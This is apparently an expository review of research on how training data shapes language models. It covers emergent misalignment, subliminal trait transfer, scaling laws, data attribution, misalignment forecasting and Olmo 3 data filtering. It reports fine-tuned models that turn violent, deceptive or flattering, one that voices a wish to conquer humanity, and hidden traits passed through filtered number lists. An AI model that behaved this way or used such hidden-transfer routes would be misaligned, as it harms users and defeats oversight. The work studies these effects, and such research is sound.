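1. The models read 1,000 documents about the character, such as encyclopedia articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web text.
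2. The models learned from questions and answers that showed only the harmless habit, in this case the rubber-duck style.

A model discouraged friendships only after both stages, although the second stage never mentioned friendship. Across three invented characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23 to 93 percent of the relevant answers. Another character combined an interest in quantum mechanics with a wish to conquer humanity, and a model that then learned only the interest began to state the wish. Learning an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead led the model to state it in at most 10 percent of answers. So a model can link two habits through a description of a character, as the explanation requires, though this doesn't prove that the same thing happened in GPT-4o.

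Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training and exposes the behaviour that training had suppressed. He compared three versions of one open model: the version trained only to predict text, the version its developers had made helpful and safe, and that safe version after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The safe version assigned it a low probability, while the other two assigned higher and very similar probabilities.

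Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly fit this account, since the models that behaved best at the start tended to deteriorate most. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and had little safety training to lose. Before fine-tuning, that version had some narrow faults but was not broadly misaligned.

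Another objection is that the models don't behave like someone who has changed character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training questions in the original model's internal representation. The closer it was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A model instructed to play an evil character, rather than fine-tuned, showed no such pattern. The researchers also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, and made similar changes to other data sets. The code versions caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average.

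These results are good evidence against a complete switch to one evil character. They are compatible with a partial change, in which different data strengthen different characters and each character affects the answers to some questions more than others. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code activates a different mixture of features than bad advice does. Domingues and colleagues note that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations properly against one another.

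### How common is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and looked for a significant difference between the two. They did this twice, with different random seeds. GPT-4o became misaligned again, and its deception score rose by 23 percentage points. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others became misaligned in one.

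The effect could be severe when it occurred. Asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

The paper's second finding, which its title refers to, is that misalignment appeared only after a model had learned most of the new task. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had already learned at least 90 percent of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 percent. The researchers also confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, the original model, but OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate copies of it, so they made the training steps much smaller instead.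 This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the new skill.

Stopping early worked less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90 percent of the task without becoming so. Some of this misalignment is hardly emergent, because a test that asks about harm to people will pick up dangerous medical advice. But Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty with financial advice. Misalignment mostly rose as the training error fell, and none of the training schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same error. Early stopping also requires someone to test for misalignment throughout training, because task performance doesn't show when to stop.

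Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while models trained on good answers to the same questions stayed near zero. Part of Ministral's score may reflect incompetence, because it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched, which may help explain its low score.

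Model size made no clear difference in the study by Domingues and colleagues, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Both findings can be true, because the largest model in the Domingues study had 70 billion weights and most of its data sets weren't code. After training on insecure code, the models in that study gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. But discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test, so the original questions can miss changes as well as exaggerate them.

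Minor features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers, and once the lengths matched, the models repeatedly cycled between misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred correct examples realigned GPT-4o, and that result may also need to be checked for the effect of answer length.

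### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the filtered lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards.

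*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Harmful traits can pass in this way as well as harmless preferences. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, an article for Live Science, that models can pick up violent tendencies from data that never refers to violence.

Measuring the effect takes care because fine-tuning on numbers can change a model's preferences even when the teacher had none. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such changes in open models and finds that a trait may rise sharply during training and then fall again. A fair test therefore needs a second student that learns from a neutral teacher, and measurements at several points during training.

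### Why a shared starting model matters

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student begin as the same model. The reason is easiest to see in a small network that reads handwritten digits, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns from labeled digits. Nobody trains its extra outputs, but they change anyway because they depend on the same internal weights. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training, receives only random noise as input, and learns to copy the teacher's extra outputs. Afterwards it recognises digits much better than chance, without having seen a digit or a label during this training.

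Suppose each network takes one small training step. Let g be the list of numbers describing how the error on digits responds to each weight. The teacher lowers its error by changing its weights by −a × g, where a is small. Let J be the table describing how the extra outputs respond to each weight, for a given noise input. The teacher's step changes those outputs by −a × Jg.

Since the student started with the same outputs, this change is exactly the gap that it has to close. A small step of size b towards closing it changes the student's weights by −ab × JᵀJg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this by g gives the effect on digits:

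change in the student's error on digits ≈ −ab × |Jg|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's error on digits must fall or stay the same, whatever noise it received.

If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different table J′ and list g′. The gap then also includes the original difference between the two networks, which has nothing to do with digits. The formula no longer contains a square, so copying the teacher may make the student better or worse at reading digits. The exact result holds only for one small step, but Li and colleagues find that part of the pattern survives over many steps. In their experiments, the transfer occurred only when the student and teacher started from the same weights.

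*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that activity. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector and the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity but kept the instruction, the preference almost stopped passing to students.

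This also explains why the trait rarely passes between different models. Each model represents cats differently, so the vector leaves different traces in the numbers each one generates. In a test with Qwen and OLMo, two models from different developers, adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had generated when it had the same traits.

### Does it depend on the fine-tuning method?

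Many people fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights, the addition is the product of a 4,000 × r table and an r × 4,000 table. If the rank r is 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied this rank in open models. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank and weaker above and below it. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

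It also depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. One model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training at rank 32, it named them in 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9 percent when the test used none. When the prompt in both training and testing introduced the model as ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 percent at rank 8. The same student named wolves in less than 1 percent of answers when the prompt called it Qwen.

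Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, and the evidence for this in open language models is strong. Blank and colleagues separately found that subliminal learning failed in three such models when they trained all the weights. Neither study settles what happened in the original experiments, most of which used OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and the effect in its models was stronger and more consistent than in open models.

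Calling the whole phenomenon an "artifact" is also too strong, because the small digit network shows the same transfer without LoRA and the derivation above doesn't involve LoRA. Even a side effect of a common fine-tuning method matters to the people who use that method.

### What a reader of the data can see

A security expert could find the flaws in Betley's code, and a doctor would recognise much of the bad medical advice. They could have rejected these datasets without foreseeing how training on them would affect a model's answers about money or the future of humanity. Subtle errors are harder to catch, and in Wang's experiments they did at least as much damage as obvious ones.

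Other data contain no error that a reader could catch. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and others on the most upvoted. The downvoted answers did more harm, but even the upvoted ones caused some broad misalignment. A reader of the owl lists sees correctly formatted numbers and cannot recognise the teacher's preference in them.

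Checking one document or one data set at a time can also miss effects that come from combining them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour when combined with other, clean data. Hahm and colleagues found that links between habits can also form across documents. They added a second set of documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned whisky together with the rubber-duck style, yet after fine-tuning on that style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of the relevant answers.

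A data set's effects depend partly on facts that aren't in the data, so even someone who read and remembered all of it would lack them. The same kind of insecure code misaligned GPT-4o but had no consistent effect on most open models. Training on the same lists of numbers may pass on a preference at one LoRA rank but not at another. We therefore can't classify a data set as safe or unsafe without specifying the model, the training method and the other training data. Screening can still remove a lot of harmful material, but it can't show that the rest will have no unwanted effects.

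These experiments are evidence against the view that controlling the training data is enough to guarantee a model's outputs. The researchers chose every fine-tuning example and were still surprised by the results. They hadn't controlled the models' earlier training, which may partly explain the surprise, given the villains that Vetter and colleagues found in web text. But that explanation doesn't apply to the digit network, because researchers can control all of its training, from the first weights onwards. Somebody who inspected the student's data would find only noise and meaningless outputs, with no sign that the student was learning to read digits. To work that out, they would have to know that the two networks started with the same weights and understand what a training step does to those weights.

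## Can the effects of training data be predicted?

For the digit network in the previous section, a short calculation predicted that one small training step would not make the student worse at reading digits. Language models learn from billions of examples over many thousands of steps, and nobody can follow them all on paper. Developers can still forecast a model's average loss well, but they are much less good at forecasting particular behaviours.

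### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to forecast larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of weights in the model and d is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. If a is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term.

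Such forecasts can be good even for expensive runs. The Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model's loss was lower than predicted. Publishing the prediction first made this a real test, because it is easy to fit a curve to known results.

Scaling laws have to be fitted carefully. The two most influential studies of scaling reached different conclusions about how to use more computing power. The first, from 2020, recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of text, and as a result several early language models learned from too little text. The second, from 2022, recommended increasing both at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues found that laws based on small models depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate,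 which controls the size of each training step. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not see a law. With 256 combinations, they obtained an accurate law from models of 4 to 34 million weights, though they warn that small errors compound when the law is extrapolated far beyond the models used to fit it. They also cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same text, whatever their size or design. If that held in general, the loss would be useful for predicting behaviour.

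### From average loss to particular tasks

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is about drug doses. A model's average loss could therefore fall while its medical answers got worse.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data and found that, as the loss falls, performance on particular tasks closely follows a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants describes task accuracy well in models of up to 17 billion weights, as long as the ratio of tokens to weights stays the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a trained network instead of a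 fixed formula to extrapolate from a model's earlier scores. On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

An error of two points is small, but these forecasts predict averages and don't identify which answers will be wrong. They also require an existing test. Before 2025, for example, nobody had a curve for how often models would suggest robbing a bank after being trained on bad advice about cars.

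### Removing one example

Scaling laws describe the effect of the amount of data. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if we added or removed particular examples. We could measure this directly by retraining the model without those examples and comparing the two versions, but doing this for millions of examples would take far too much computation.

Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. We reduce the weight of one example very slightly, calculate how fast the fitted model moves, and assume that it would keep moving at that rate until the example was gone. In the form that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the estimate for removing one of N examples is

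change in the model's weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹g

The gradient g measures how the loss on that example changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. When the curve is sharp, moving the weights quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so removing one example moves the weights less.

Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, and its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². With the training examples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the average loss is smallest when θ is their mean, 10. For the example 30, g is 10 − 30 = −20. H is 1 and N is 5, so the estimated change in θ from removing that example is −20/5 = −4, which would make θ 6. Refitting the model to 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 5.

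The estimate is wrong because it treats a curve as a straight line. If we lower the weight of 30 from 1/5 by an amount ε, the best value of θ is (10 − 30ε)/(1 − ε). This value first falls at a rate of 20 per unit of ε. The rate increases as the other four numbers make up more of the data, reaching 31.25 when the 30 is completely removed. The influence function uses the initial rate throughout. For a mean of N numbers, its estimate is (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is 80 percent for five numbers and almost 100 percent for a million.

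Removing several examples at once adds another error to the prediction. Removing only the 8 raises the mean by 0.5, and removing only the 30 lowers it by 5. If we add these exact effects, we predict a mean of 5.5 after removing both, but the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

The formula is harder to apply to large networks. For a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the average loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, and neither is true of a neural network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that even without those assumptions, the formula can approximate the effect of an example on a long training run, which may explain why it works as often as it does.

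### Datamodels and differentiating through training

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2022 with datamodels. They train many models on random subsets of the data and record some output of each, such as its loss on one test question. They then fit a simple formula that predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset:

predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the included examples

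The formula gives an immediate prediction for a new subset, but fitting it takes a great many training runs. Adding up the scores can also go wrong in the same way it did for 8 and 30.

The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) needs only one original training run. Each training step changes the weights slightly by ordinary arithmetic, so calculus applies to the whole sequence. The method starts with the finished model's loss on one question and works backwards through the steps. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered the final loss, and how much each example in that step contributed. Adding up each example's contributions gives its exact initial rate, without approximating H or assuming that training reached a minimum. The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so developers may have to modify a standard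 training procedure.

### Scores against real retraining

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score, which they calculate as follows.

1. Choose many random sets of training examples, for example 300 sets that each contain 1 percent of the data.
2. Predict how removing each set would change the model's loss on a question.
3. Retrain the model without each set and measure the actual changes.
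4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. A score of 1 means that the order is exactly right, and 0 means that there is no relation.

The score depends only on order, so a method can score 1 and still get the sizes of the effects wrong. In the example with five numbers, the influence function ranks the five possible removals correctly, but each estimate is 20 percent too small.

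Ilyas and Engstrom report scores close to 1 for small removals, and their predictions are also about the right size. But each question needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 500 questions take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring combinations of questions in a single pass. With 50 passes for 500 questions, however, the score drops from 0.91 to 0.34 for an image network and from above 0.99 to 0.39 for a small language model.

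Methods that follow the course of training but need less computation have often assumed a simpler training algorithm than developers use. Most modern models learn with AdamW, which adjusts each step using running averages from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) accounted for these averages and raised the scores for GPT-2 from between 0.37 and 0.48 to between 0.73 and 0.84. They tested removing an example from a single training step. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps still to come, so the effects of examples early in a long run are the hardest to estimate.

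Predictions about pretraining are much weaker. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) trained a language model with 50 million weights on subsets of web text. Its method accounts for overlap between examples, since a model usually learns less from a tenth article on a subject than from the first. The method scored 0.36, while two widely used older methods scored 0.17 and 0.12. Checking the predictions meant retraining a model for every subset, which is why the model was so small.

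| Source | Model and training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image network, 1% of data removed | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image network, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73–0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.28–0.67 |
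| Min and colleagues | 50-million-weight language model, pretraining | 0.36 |

The scores are not strictly comparable because the teams removed different things, but they suggest that prediction works best for small changes to a short training run.

### Which change, and in which behaviour?

Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers have usually blamed approximation errors. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found another cause. They trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing. Its average loss has a single minimum, so they could accurately calculate the effects of changing the data.

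Even the exact rankings depended on which effect was measured. The examples that most affected the classifier's loss on a picture were not the ones that most affected its raw score for the right answer. Removing examples gave a different ranking from increasing their weight. The ranking by the effect of one extra training step was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of slightly changing an example's weight and then refitting completely. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being inaccurate, so a developer has to decide which change and which behaviour matter before choosing between them.

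*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless articles. Coalson's team then corrected for this and discouraged learning from roughly 2 percent of the tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

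The repetition in web text also makes it harder to trace a model's outputs to the documents that influenced them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts so they would know which documents each fact came from. TRAK, a standard method for tracing outputs to training data, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

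Part of the problem was the usual loss, which gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues tried an alternative loss that gives a token with a predicted probability of 99 percent a hundred times as much weight as the usual loss does. Combining this loss with scoring each document by its most relevant tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

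### The same data with different random seeds

As the experiments on underspecification showed, the same data can produce different models when the random seed changes. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of any prediction from data accordingly:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes

The averages are taken over random seeds. Better attribution can reduce the first term but not the second, because the data are the same in every run. Random choices also affect the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three well-known methods give inconsistent scores to the same examples when only the shuffling of the data changes. An example can matter mainly because it changes the variance. In a small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the prediction from any particular run much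 harder to anticipate.

The average loss hardly depends on the random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs of a language model with 300 million weights. Behaviour can vary much more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning the same small Llama model on the same ordinary instructions led to a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

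In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5 percent of one another. They then fine-tuned every network to work out the angle between two lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent across the networks.

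Only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did well on the test, so choosing networks by their loss would not have helped. Whether a network did well depended on the internal map of the cities it had formed. When Yang and Park transferred a good network's map to poor ones, their accuracy rose to about 28 percent, but training a poor network to imitate the good one's outputs did not produce this improvement. These were tiny networks in an artificial world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. The results still show that the same data and the same loss do not guarantee the same behaviour after further training.

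Developers can remove this uncertainty by fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do to predict how one specific run would have turned out. But a fixed seed only makes a run repeatable. Developers still don't know before the first run whether they have picked a good seed.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether anyone can predict from a data set that fine-tuning on it will make a model misbehave. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a data set and a type of failure, and the forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the data will make the failure meaningfully more common.

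The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and deliberately poor work. Ten of the data sets each contain subtle examples of one failure in one field, such as business advice that flatters the user. The team kept only examples that an AI safety monitor did not flag. Six more contain correct answers to factual questions. The remaining sixteen are samples of real training conversations or instructions, most of them with bad examples mixed in at rates of 10 to 50 percent.

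To find the right answers, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure before and after training. Every question had one misaligned option. A failure counted as having emerged if models chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than the drift that harmless data cause in the same model.

The final test had 426 cases. They covered the five most capable models and nine data sets, none of which had been used to build the forecaster. Failures emerged in about 22 percent of the cases.

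The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when given 100 examples from the data set and a description of the target model. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448, but they were also weaker models than the other forecasters, so their low score may not be evidence about self-knowledge in particular.

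Chen and colleagues did better by combining four signals:

- how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how strongly and consistently the data push a model towards that failure, in the judgment of a language model that works from an AI auditor's report on the data;
- the strongest push towards any of the 16 failures;
- how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answers.

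A logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines these signals. This forecaster scored 0.801 and beat forecasters that were given the behaviour of weaker models trained on the same data. Of the two signals that come from reading the data, the regression relies almost entirely on the broader one, so its forecasts depend more on whether the data is generally harmful than on any link between a particular data set and a particular failure.

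The system's probabilities are also fairly trustworthy. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 otherwise), was 0.134, where lower is better. Forecasting the overall rate of 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than that constant forecast.

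The results cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which models copy example answers, and only data sets of 1,000 examples. Nobody knows yet whether the method works for pretraining or reinforcement learning. A model's answers on a multiple-choice test also may not match its behaviour in conversation. When the team used their signals to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models were usually less misaligned on the multiple-choice test than models trained on all the data. In open conversations with an automated auditor, GPT-4.1's misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, but the margins of error overlapped.

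### How precise would the predictions have to be?

On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the four-signal forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. Suppose a developer uses it to screen 100 data sets, 22 of which would cause some failure, and it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless sets. It would catch about 15 of the 22, miss about 7, and wrongly flag about 24 of the harmless ones. That is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but the developer couldn't use it to guarantee that the approved data sets are safe.

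The forecaster's measured success rate does not support a statistical guarantee, although such a rate could in principle. The 426 test cases come from only 27 fine-tuned models, so they are far from independent, and the next data set a developer considers is not a random draw from the same collection. Someone who wanted to get harmful data past the forecaster would choose examples it predicts wrongly. Scaling laws have a similar weakness, because they are curves that fit past runs well and no theorem limits how far the next run can depart from them.

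The most accurate attribution methods need a finished training run, and they predict the effects of small changes to its data. A developer can use them to estimate how removing 1 percent of the data would change the answer to one question. A universal guarantee would have to cover every question, and analyzing each one takes several times as much compute as training the model.

Even a perfect prediction of training's effects would not be enough to guarantee a model's outputs. A developer who records the data, their order and every random choice can predict the final weights by carrying out the training, and those weights contain everything that training did to the model. But to guarantee that no answer exceeds the maximum dose, the developer would still have to prove that this holds for questions nobody has asked.

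## Can all of a model's training data be controlled?

Developers need to know what is in the training data to trace an item's effect on a model or to leave harmful items out. They can easily check a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages that strangers wrote, and companies rarely publish details of their data. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models are an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of the models' training in *Olmo 3*, and they also released the data and code.

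### From web pages to training data

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with everything the archive had collected by the end of 2024 and reduced it in stages.

| Stage | What the team removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Original archive | Nothing | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
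| Exact duplicates | Further copies of the same page | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Pages that differ only in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |

Software made these decisions page by page. Two more programs then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. The quality program was trained to distinguish question-and-answer texts and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a "high-quality" page is one that resembles a question-and-answer text or a chatbot conversation.

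To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many models with only 30 million weights, each on a different mixture. They used the results to fit formulas that predict test scores from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. In a trial with larger models, the new mixture of web topics improved the average but made results slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The team also repeated the best pages. In one example, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and used the top 5 percent seven times.

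The final pretraining set has 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 14 percent and computer code 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04 percent.

The models then learn from smaller sets, first 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that help them handle long documents. More than half of the first set is synthetic, which usually means that other language models wrote or rewrote the text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the last stage, which turns the models into assistants, at 45 billion tokens.

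### How long would people need to read it?

Suppose that a token is three-quarters of a word on average, and that a careful reader manages 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. For the pretraining set alone,

5.93 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 4.4 trillion words

4.4 trillion words ÷ 250 ≈ 18 billion minutes ≈ 300 million hours

300 million hours ÷ 2,000 ≈ 150,000 years of full-time work

At $20 an hour, reading the documents would cost about $6 billion. That is roughly two thousand times the cost of the computing time for the 32-billion-weight model, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate at $2.75 million. Even glancing at each document for ten seconds would take more than 5,000 years of work. Readers could skip the repeated pages, but checking the filters would also mean looking at some of the 240 billion documents the team threw away.

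The data from later training stages is more manageable. Reading the 45 billion tokens of the last stage would take about 1,100 person-years, which a very large company could afford. One person could read a set like the 6,000 examples of insecure code that misaligned GPT-4o in two or three weeks, at a minute per example.

Language models can process text much faster than people can, and developers already use them to screen training data. The Olmo team used one model to detect personal information on the first page of every academic PDF, and another to identify the document's type from its first 5,000 characters. This screening removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs. But a developer who relies on such a model has to trust a second learned system, whose own training text nobody has read in full either.

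### Four degrees of control

A developer should at least know where the training data came from. Developers who use Common Crawl can look up each page's address, but the address often doesn't show who wrote the text or why. The public usually knows much less about the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what leading companies had published about filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. Several companies mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked.

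A complete record of training data would list every item, and when in training and how often the model learned from it. Olmo 3 comes close, although its published training sets are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Small developers can keep good records too. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, lists 68 datasets with the licence, number of unique tokens and number of repeats for each, although some of these datasets are not available to outsiders.

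Researchers can at least search a model's training data if there is a record of it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), on what language models report about themselves, counts how often certain phrases occur in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens. Its counts for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, are less exact because they come from a collection that only approximates the model's training data.

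Even a good record of a model's training data has a gap if another model wrote some of that data. Olmo 3 was trained on reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and its record includes that reasoning but not Gemini's own training data. As the experiments with owls and lists of numbers showed, a model's outputs can pass on traits that no reader would notice in them, though mainly to models with the same starting weights.

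Developers can go further and screen every item. A person or program checks each one against stated criteria and removes those that fail. Developers now do this routinely for trillions of tokens, as the Olmo team did for spam and duplicates. But screening only covers the properties that somebody thought to list, and a page that passes may have other properties that matter.

Finally, a developer might choose every item in the training set for a reason. People do this for small fine-tuning sets and for some narrow systems, such as a sensor that learns from measurements on one production line. No developer does this when pretraining a general language model. Developers choose sources, filters and proportions, and those choices determine which pages are included. Olmo 3 therefore learned from uncontrolled experience, even though there is an almost complete record of its training data.

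### Removing a subject before training

Screening may still be enough for a narrower purpose, such as keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. They then tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for dangerous ones.

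Their filter had two parts:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, could take a second look at the flagged documents and return the harmless ones.

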